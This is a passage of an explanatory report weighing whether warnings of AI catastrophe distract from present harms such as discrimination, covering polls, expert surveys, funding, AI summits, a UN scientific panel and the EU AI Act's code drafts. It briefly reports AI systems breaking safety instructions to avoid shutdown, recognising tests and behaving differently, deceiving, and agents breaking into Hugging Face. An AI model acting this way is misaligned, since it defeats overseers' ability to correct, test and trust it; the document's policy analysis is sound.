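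YouGov did not ask people to compare extinction with other harms. Someone can call extinction "somewhat likely" and still worry more about losing a job, so the poll does not contradict Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants rated immediate harms as more likely. Questions about policy are no easier to interpret. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 83% of Americans favoured "regulating or slowing" the development of AI. That group could include both people who want audits of hiring software and people who want a halt to superintelligence.

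### How AI researchers and other experts rank them

Experts are also more worried about catastrophe when the question is only about catastrophe. AI Impacts, a group focused on existential risk, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial newspaper Portfolio, gives the main results. On the general question of how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the researchers' median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. These figures cover existential risk in general, not extinction alone.

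The same researchers also said how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, which produced a different order:

| Scenario | Share who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups obtain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69% to 72% |
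| Authoritarian governments use AI to control their people | 69% to 72% |
| AI increases inequality | 69% to 72% |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |

The two sets of answers are compatible, because a researcher who gives permanent disempowerment a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen, and may already see false information spreading. The survey doesn't show agreement on what to do. About 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but when asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than today's and 34% chose a slower one.

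In the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question. Critics have also suspected that people who found the topic silly gave up partway through. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey reached its final page, too many for dropouts to have moved the median much. People who never started the survey are a larger source of uncertainty. For the latest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580.

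The survey also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruited from. Company researchers may well hold different views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics among them were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities.

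When more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main worry in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that just 4.5% named bias and 4.0% privacy. The low figure for existential risk is therefore weak support for the distraction claim, since answers to an open question scatter over so many subjects that none gets a large share.

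*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) narrowed the range of answers by asking 272 experts to choose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. Instead, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power, and 22.1% disinformation. The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities each received 21.6%.

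Discrimination is not among those top five, and few researchers named bias in answer to the open question. If another subject is drawing experts' concern away from discrimination, it is more likely to be disinformation than extinction.

### Media coverage

News about AI covers many subjects besides the two in this dispute. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news articles on AI from around the world by the kind of risk they covered. Societal risks accounted for 50.6% of the articles, followed by legal risks and risks to people's rights. Existential risks accounted for 7.24%. The ranking was broadly similar across regions. Even if every article about existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, the loss would have been about one in fourteen of the articles sorted.

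Politics explains part of the difference in how outlets cover AI risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that American outlets on the left and right gave similar shares of their coverage to misinformation, 21.6% and 20.8%, but that their coverage of discrimination and toxic content depended strongly on their political leaning. Some right-leaning outlets also wrote about AI that might "annihilate humankind" or escape human control. If a reader sees much about extinction and little about bias, the political leaning of the outlets they read may be the reason.

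These counts predate the alarm of 2026. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, attention for most of the previous two years had been mainly on how AI could help or harm the economy. That changed after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Many non-experts joined the discussion that followed, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The 7.24% figure would probably be higher for that month.

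If extinction took up a larger share of AI coverage, that wouldn't prove it distracted from present harms, because total coverage can grow as well. For example, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the open letters of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the letters. ChatGPT could have raised interest in every AI topic at once, so a fairer comparison holds general interest in AI constant. With that adjustment, more searches about existential risk went with slightly more searches about algorithmic bias, though the difference could be chance, slightly fewer about AI ethics, and clearly fewer about copyright.

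The comparison works only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, and news events surely did. On the claim about media attention, the figures from 2023 and earlier are evidence that warnings of catastrophe did not draw much attention away from present harms, though they may have drawn away a little. The question is still open for 2026.

### Research money

Critics can point out that Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety research, a figure Loi and colleagues cite, is far more than the best-known organisations working on present harms have received in grants. But this difference in funding doesn't show that the money was diverted from work on present harms, because a funder that exists largely to prevent catastrophes might otherwise have spent it on pandemics.

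If warnings of catastrophe had drawn attention away from present harms, organisations working on those harms would be receiving less money than they otherwise would. The available grant records from 2023, when warnings of extinction first drew wide attention, show increases. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American philanthropy, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for Gebru's DAIR Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms, though they set no timetable.

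These are among the most famous organisations in the field, and the public quarrel may have brought them donors that smaller groups never reached. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so money awarded in 2023 may reflect decisions made before the letters. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers covers a longer period and gives a rough idea of where researchers put their effort. From 2020 to 2025, safety papers' share of the total grew substantially, while ethics papers' share stayed roughly the same. Safety research seems to have grown mostly by drawing effort from subjects other than ethics, or with new money.

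On this evidence, funders probably did not take money away from work on present harms during the first year of alarm about catastrophe. Ethics research might still have grown faster without the competition. Neither grants nor conference papers show how AI companies divide their own research budgets.

### Law-making, and the claim that alarm helps

Some people think that alarm about catastrophe has helped measures against present harms. Häggström rejects the idea that work on catastrophic risk and work on present harms compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources. If warnings of extinction bring more people to AI policy, some of them may also work on preventing discrimination.

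There is a little evidence that warnings of catastrophe increase public concern about present harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms, though the third study did not clearly confirm this. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that people who fear uncontrollable AI also tend to worry more about misinformation and to think there is too little regulation. One fear may increase the other, or anxious people may worry about both.

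The sequence of events in law-making suggests, but only weakly, that warnings of catastrophe drew attention to present harms rather than away from them. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI covering bias, privacy, lost jobs and more extreme dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. In Europe, some members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter with one of their own. They doubted its warnings about extinction, but their letter may have sped up the AI Act. The European Commission had already proposed that law in 2021, so the alarm of 2023 can't explain why it addresses discrimination. ChatGPT had also made AI a political subject before either open letter appeared, and might have led to the same bills without them.

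*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords committee which concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The near-term security risks the committee listed were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. Legislators who set aside extinction risk don't necessarily focus on discrimination instead.

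The law-making version is most plausible for agendas with room for few topics, such as those of international summits, some of which have spent most of their time on extreme risks. Officials may also be more receptive to warnings of catastrophe than the people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. In a survey of national-security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security*, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Such views could influence what officials work on, although those in national security would probably not have spent that time on biased hiring software.

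To show that warnings of extinction displaced a law, researchers would need to identify a specific bill and find evidence that legislators gave its time or votes to catastrophic risk. A bill on discrimination can also fail because companies lobbied against it, or because the government opposes all regulation, as the accelerationists do. American states have passed laws on both concerns, so researchers could compare states. If such warnings do displace laws, bills on discrimination should stall more often in states that take up catastrophic risk than in similar states that don't. The L.A. Times reported in September 2026 that policymakers "from Washington to Sacramento" were racing to impose new guardrails on AI, so the coming legislative sessions should provide many cases to study.

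## How do the AI summits and the United Nations divide their agendas?

Summit agendas are a good test of the distraction claim because summits have room for few topics. Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India. In July 2026 the United Nations (UN) opened its own forum in Geneva. The first summit concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced systems. Later hosts gave more time to investment, access and development, which left less time for catastrophic risk, but discrimination did not become a main subject either.

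### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) agreed on a declaration that mentions both bias and catastrophic risk, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They noted that people already use AI in housing, employment and justice. They listed fairness and "bias mitigation" among the issues that needed attention, called all of these issues critically important, and welcomed the work of existing international bodies on them. They then warned that "frontier" AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not.

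The governments mentioned bias but planned joint work only on catastrophic risk. Their agenda had two items, a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI and national policies to deal with them.

Ten countries and the EU signed a declaration at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Although the title also names innovation and inclusivity, the most specific promise concerned extreme risks. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the ministers agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. Their two examples of severe risk were a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight.

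At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. A year later, both accepted the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. Its preamble says that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares its benefits. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counts seven pillars in the declaration, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, and secure and trusted systems.

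| Summit | On fairness and inclusion | On safety and severe harm | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Fairness" and "bias mitigation" need attention | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 | None of the governments present |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | "Inclusivity" is one of three aims | Thresholds for risks that would be unacceptable without safeguards | 27 countries and the EU | China and Brazil, among others that had signed at Bletchley |
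| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be inclusive and ethical | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | About 60 countries, including China and India, and the EU | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI should be inclusive, and all humanity should share its benefits | Secure and trusted AI is one of seven pillars | 88 countries and organisations, including the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom | None of the leading AI powers |

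Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on an Indian government information portal, gives a later count of 91 signatories.

The Bletchley signatories explicitly named bias, even though critics accused them of overlooking present harms. The table therefore doesn't fit a simple story in which governments began addressing discrimination because they had stopped worrying about catastrophe. Governments at the later summits favoured the word "inclusive", which is vaguer. It can refer to how a system treats people or merely to how many people can use it, and a government could give a whole population access to a program that works badly for half of them.

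### Why the declarations changed

Each host steered its summit towards its own goals. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister in 2023, hoped to make his country a centre for AI safety. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to attract investment, and announced that companies would spend 109 billion euros on AI in France. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants in New Delhi hoped to find a way for middle powers to benefit from AI, so that a few American and Chinese companies would not keep most of the gains.

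Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign at Bletchley, and the same three signed the ministerial statement in Seoul. Paris drew participants from more than 100 countries. As the summits grew, so did the share of governments present that buy AI systems rather than build them. These governments have good reason to ask about access and cost before the behaviour of models that no company in their country could train.

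The effect of the guest lists is hard to separate from that of American politics. Donald Trump returned to the presidency three weeks before the Paris summit. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's statement, but the British government objected that it lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. In the same month, Britain dropped bias from the remit of its AI institute. One of the two refusals therefore came from a government that wanted more attention to severe risks.

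The United States may have accepted the New Delhi text because of its content, since it had no more legal force than the Paris one. According to Vikaspedia, the signatories stressed respect for national sovereignty. A government opposed to regulation can also share the text's aims of growth and access. Fortune describes the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". A declaration that the United States, China and the EU can all sign probably commits them to little on either bias or catastrophic risk.

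Civil society groups had pressed for a broader agenda from the start. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity and objecting that the organisers had left out the workers and communities AI already affected. Later summits did broaden, but pressure from these groups was probably not the main cause. The hosts had their own reasons to promote most of the added subjects. If the groups had been the main influence, the later texts should contain firmer promises on discrimination, but the signatories in Paris and New Delhi mostly offered general words such as "inclusive" and "human-centric".

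### What two expert bodies tell governments

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, sorts risks into three groups:

- **Malicious use**, such as cyberattacks, manipulation, and help with biological or chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions**, in which a system fails or acts against its users' intentions.
- **Systemic risks**, which arise from widespread use, such as effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

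The 2025 edition classed bias as a malfunction, alongside loss of control. Computer Weekly reported that this edition warned of stereotypes and unequal allocation of resources, and found current techniques for reducing bias unreliable. Bengio's team wrote that expert opinion on loss of control varied greatly. The 2026 edition, which has a narrower scope, still classes loss of control and unreliable systems as malfunctions but no longer has a section on bias. A minister who reads only this edition could easily think that bias had become less serious, but the editors did not find that.

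The UN has an expert body with a wider scope, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published a preliminary first report on 1 July 2026. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 with the same resolution that set up the Geneva forum. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending press freedom. The members can describe evidence and disagreements but not prescribe policy, and their mandate excludes military uses of AI.

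The panel treats discrimination as something that already happens, writing that current models "exclude and discriminate against many individuals, communities and cultures". Its most detailed evidence concerns language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers build and test AI for a small fraction of them, although more than 1,000 others have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure to be included. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The panel also says that 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, though an earlier passage makes a similar point only about deepfake pornography.

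The panel says less about the kind of bias that ProPublica looked for in COMPAS. It finds growing evidence that poorly designed or tested systems contribute to discriminatory outcomes, and cites three papers on hiring software and methods for detecting discrimination. It doesn't estimate how many people lose jobs, loans or their liberty because of biased systems. It also notes that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings, so the harm could be larger or smaller in the countries where most people live.

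On loss of control, the panel is most definite about the lack of protection. It writes that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that nobody can guarantee scientifically that AI agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave differently during it, which weakens the tests regulators would rely on. The panel adds that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make control harder. These examples predate OpenAI's disclosure later in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the panel's case did not depend on that incident.

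The UN's climate panel attaches terms such as "likely" and "very likely" to its findings, each with a defined range of probability. The AI panel has no such scale, so readers must judge its confidence from its wording and evidence.

| Finding | How firmly the panel puts it | Evidence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Current models exclude some communities | As a plain fact | Performance across languages, mistranslations |
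| Biased systems contribute to discriminatory outcomes | Evidence "is growing" | Research on hiring software and on detecting discrimination |
| Some AI agents violate their instructions | Evidence "is accumulating" | Mostly laboratory tests |
| People lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems | As a plain fact | Deception by models, models that recognise tests |
| People will permanently lose control | Not claimed, and no probability given | None |

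The first of the two facts describes a harm, and the second describes a missing defence against a harm that may or may not happen. Someone could accept everything the panel writes about loss of control and still think a catastrophe is very unlikely. The panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it never discusses human extinction.

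In a closing list, the panel names areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One is whether AI will enable private groups to start pandemics, a risk it calls poorly understood. The panel presents the list as a set of examples, so the absence of discrimination and loss of control doesn't show that it considers those questions settled.

The panel concludes that most of the instruments needed to govern AI already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. This conclusion fits discrimination better than loss of control. For discrimination, the panel can point to impact assessments and to more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities that show how human rights considerations guide regulators. But it describes the central technical problems of loss of control as unsolved, so if a government ordered a company to keep its AI agents under control, the company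 might not know how.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to every member state. In January 2026 its organisers began consulting governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. They asked for written submissions on seven themes from the General Assembly's resolution:

1. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI
2. Capacity-building, meaning help for countries to gain the skills, equipment and institutions they need
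3. The social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
4. Compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance
5. Human rights
6. Transparency, accountability and human oversight
7. Open-source software, open data and open models

The consultation drew more than 1,500 submissions, and each respondent could choose up to four topics. According to IT-Online, which reported the UN's account of the results, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency and oversight also ranked high, as did the social and ethical implications of AI. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after July.

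These rankings are a weaker guide to priorities than they seem. A respondent who picked four themes at random would include any given theme 57% of the time, so a high rank reflects how many people chose a theme more than how strongly they felt about it. If 90 of 100 respondents considered human rights the most important theme and the other ten left it out, while all 100 included safety as their fourth choice, safety would rank first even though nobody considered it most important. The form also had no separate option for discrimination or catastrophic risk. People worried about biased courtroom software could choose human rights, accountability, social implications or safety, and people worried about losing control of AI could choose safety or human oversight.

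The delegates met on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* adds that more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations. On the first morning, the scientific panel presented its report, and governments and other groups made statements to the full meeting before smaller sessions began. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that the session on AI's social and economic implications ran at the same time as the one on capacity-building, so a delegation with a single AI specialist had to choose between them.

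According to the United Nations, the organisers also put safety and human rights in separate sessions, grouping safety with the compatibility of national approaches, and human rights with transparency, accountability and human oversight. This division differs from the one between catastrophic risk and present harms. Human oversight is the main protection against loss of control, yet it went to the human rights session. Testing whether a hospital's diagnostic program works equally well for men and women could reasonably have gone to either session.

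The safety session lasted nearly three hours, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*. The UN's disaster-risk office and its computing centre facilitated it. Holding separate sessions meant that neither subject could take time from the other, but also that people who disagreed about what safety should cover could spend the day in different rooms. Five civil society coalitions later complained, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), that attention to human rights had varied greatly between themes and that they had few chances to speak with governments directly.

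After the meeting, the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four points on which they saw views converging:

1. AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit, and closing them takes lasting investment.
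3. Governments and companies must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone.

None of the four points mentions loss of control, catastrophic risk or discrimination. The third covers discrimination implicitly, since equal treatment is a human right, and the first refers to risks in general. Safety had ranked first in most groups' submissions but did not become a separate point of agreement. The co-chairs were looking for common ground, so safety may lack its own point because delegates disagreed about it, not because they ignored it. Capacity-building, the governments' first choice, appears in two of the four points.

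### What participants meant by "safety"

Part of the difficulty was that people meant different things by "safety". At Bletchley it mostly meant preventing people from misusing frontier models or losing control of them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Geneva meeting that AI should become "safer, fairer, more accessible and more ethical", which treats safety and fairness as separate qualities. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the commitments G7 leaders made in France a few weeks earlier included "safety-by-design", chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age, and joint measures against AI-generated images of child abuse.

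Some participants wanted "safety" to cover human rights too, for different reasons. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, placed human rights under AI safety in its submission to the consultation. The civil society coalitions also wanted a broad definition. They want governments to treat gender as a structural part of safety, and they count sexual deepfakes made without consent as safety failures in their own right.

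These positions sound alike but could lead to very different rules. If developers' own tests define safety, treating human rights as part of safety could reduce a legal duty to an item on an internal checklist. The coalitions want human rights law to set the standard for safety work instead. They ask for social audits, assessments of how a system will affect women before anyone uses it, and minimum performance levels for each demographic group in medicine, courts and welfare. They also reject measurements designed by the companies that sell the systems. Whether a broader definition of safety would help people who suffer discrimination depends on who decides if a system meets it.

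Organisations that chose safety in the consultation may have been thinking of a runaway AI agent, a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, or a deepfake of a politician. Safety's first place therefore does not show that most groups outside government put catastrophic risk first, although some surely did.

### What participants meant by "red lines"

The term "red line" is just as ambiguous. In this debate it usually means a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would forbid outright, but people disagree about what to forbid, and some use it for rules that forbid nothing.

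The civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, base their red lines on human rights law. They propose banning or suspending uses that no government could justify as lawful, necessary and proportionate. Their examples are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring that leads to worse treatment, manipulative design, systems that enable lethal force, targeting decisions without meaningful human control, and systems that meaningfully add to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

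Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a consensus among scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators or help with weapons of mass destruction. The article proposes that developers should have to show their national authorities that a system will not do these things.

A Computer Weekly headline and other sources also used the name "red lines" for the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. The thresholds are a different kind of rule, because a model that reaches one becomes unacceptable only if its developer can't add adequate safeguards. Four cases show what each approach would do.

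| Case | Civil society coalitions | Scientists in Beijing | Ministers in Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use AI to identify everyone who crosses a city square | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
| A company builds a model that can copy itself without permission | Not listed | Forbidden | Allowed with adequate safeguards |
| A company builds a model that gives real help with a biological weapon | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed with adequate safeguards |
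| A hiring program rejects qualified Black applicants more often than white ones | Not listed | Not covered | Not covered |

Human rights campaigners and AI safety researchers agree most clearly on biological weapons. Both want to forbid help with them, so a first international agreement might start there. The agreement would still need a test for what counts as meaningful help, since an ordinary biology textbook also helps a little.

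The last row is more surprising because the coalitions care a great deal about discrimination, yet their examples don't include ordinary biased software. They describe the list as illustrative, so the omission may mean little. But an outright ban also suits some harms better than others. A government can forbid all mass surveillance, but biased software is harder to ban because almost every decision program makes slightly different errors for different groups, and the COMPAS dispute showed that people can disagree about which errors count. The coalitions propose other remedies for this kind of harm, including minimum performance levels and a right to challenge a decision. An international agreement made up only of red lines would therefore do little for most people rejected by a biased program.

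Some campaigners want a single list for both concerns. The Future Society, a nonprofit, helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, which asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons and critical infrastructure, but also human rights, justice and the manipulation of children. Its test is whether an application, capability or behaviour causes "large-scale, irreversible societal harms". This can include present harms, though it favours those that affect many people at once. A single wrongful detention caused by a biased risk score might be irreversible for the person detained, but it would not be large in scale.

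### What developing countries asked for

Governments' preference for capacity-building is easier to understand from the position of a country that builds no advanced AI. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The panel also cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A developing-country government without one may have nobody who can check a lending program for bias or a new model for dangerous capabilities.

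The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, used its statement to the Dialogue (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026) to ask for money and for measurable progress on promises that governments had already made. CADE reports that the co-chairs' summary contains similar calls for investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. The aim is to let countries develop and govern AI themselves, since a country that only has access to foreign systems depends on whatever safeguards their makers chose.

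Those safeguards often work worse in languages other than English. The panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data, and that protections against misuse may not fit local habits. A fraud in East Africa, for example, might use a mobile money service and a local language that the developer never tested. Here the gap in data is both a fairness and a safety problem, and local experts with the means to test models could work on both.

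But capacity-building may serve neither concern. A government could spend the money on data centres without hiring anyone to examine the systems that run in them. It could also use better AI to watch its own citizens. The four points of agreement from Geneva don't rule this out, because they call for investment but set no share for oversight.

Coalitions of campaigners from developing countries, including the Global South Alliance, want capacity-building to include human rights expertise and stronger regulators. They ask governments to treat AI governance as a matter of rights rather than "solely a developmental one". They point out that poorer countries bear most of the burden of the mining, energy use and poorly paid labour behind AI, while the profits go elsewhere. They also want all AI development to start from a precautionary approach. But their governments, which had the stronger position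 in Geneva, put access to skills and equipment first. Diplomats and campaigners who speak of "the priorities of the global South" may therefore mean either programme.

The coalitions think this imbalance is partly due to who could attend. They found women and Indigenous peoples poorly represented, and asked the UN to help participants from the global South get visas for the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

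## What weight does European law give to each?

Unlike the summit declarations, the European Union's AI Act is binding law. It came into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its duties start later. It addresses bias mainly through rules on using AI to make important decisions about people, and catastrophic risk mainly through rules for the companies that build the most capable models.

### The Act's two tracks

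The first track covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, judging loan applicants and, in some cases, helping police estimate whether a person will reoffend. A company that sells such a system must manage its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. According to the introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and so must companies that use one to judge creditworthiness or price insurance. Ordinary private employers don't have to make this assessment when they use a system to sort job applications.

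The second track covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. All developers of these models must document them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

Judged by its penalties, the EU AI Act doesn't rank catastrophic risk above discrimination. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on either is 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7%, are for a short list of banned uses, such as social scoring and predicting whether someone will commit a crime purely from their personality or profile.

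### How the Act defines risk

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An official could multiply the two to get an expected value, but the definition doesn't require this. It also provides no way to compare a wrongful job rejection with a death.

People on both sides of the dispute could therefore appeal to the same sentence. In the first draft of a code for general-purpose models, experts called for stricter measures for "more significant risks or uncertain risks of severe harm". But CDT Europe (2024), the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, cited the definition to argue that well-documented harms should come before severe ones whose likelihood nobody knows.

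The definition of systemic risk is narrower, and a risk must pass three tests to meet it:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
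3. It can spread widely through the companies and products that depend on the models.

Equal treatment is a fundamental right, and one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages at its start) lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of these risks. Discrimination by a general-purpose model can therefore be a systemic risk. Whether it usually is depends on the first test, because much simpler software also discriminates.

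### Discrimination in the drafts of the code

The Act sets out the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the groups that drafted it. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risks, and Mattias Samwald, an AI researcher, chaired the one on identifying those risks. Developers don't have to sign the code, but those that refuse must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

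Large-scale discrimination started on the main list of risks and had left it by the third draft.

| Version | Where discrimination stood | What the provider had to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Last of six listed risks | Draw on the list as a basis for assessing and reducing risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | On the compulsory list | Assess it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On the optional list | Consider it where reasonably foreseeable, and assess it further only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities |
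| Final code, July 2025 | Among the examples of possible risks | Draw on the examples when listing possible risks, and assess discrimination fully only if it passes the tests for systemic risk |

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs described their list of systemic risks as open to change. The law firm Latham & Watkins summarises the six risks as cyber offences, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that the third draft moved discrimination to an optional list, leaving four compulsory risks.

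The final code also stopped listing automated AI research separately, so the cuts weren't limited to present harms. But it still covers most of that subject under loss of control, which includes models that create or improve other models. It covers discrimination less fully. It includes "discriminatory bias" in a list of model tendencies that may give rise to a systemic risk, and its entry on manipulation mentions exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics. Neither requires a provider to assess ordinary bias in hiring or lending.

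### The argument over the change

Civil society groups criticized the list even when it included discrimination. CDT Europe objected that discrimination came last and that the first draft covered it only when it was "large-scale" and "illegal". "Large-scale" could lead developers to neglect small minorities, whom equality law exists to protect, and "illegal" tied the risk to laws that do not fully cover, for example, discrimination based on social class. CDT Europe called the order of the list "backwards", because researchers had documented bias in existing models but had little evidence that those models added much to the danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a version of the distraction claim, it warned that work on speculative risks would use up developers' limited capacity for compliance.

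The complaint that catastrophic risks lack evidence was stronger in December 2024 than it is now, after developers' precautions against biological weapons in 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face in 2026. These events weaken the case for putting discrimination first more than the case for including it, since neither weakens the evidence of bias.

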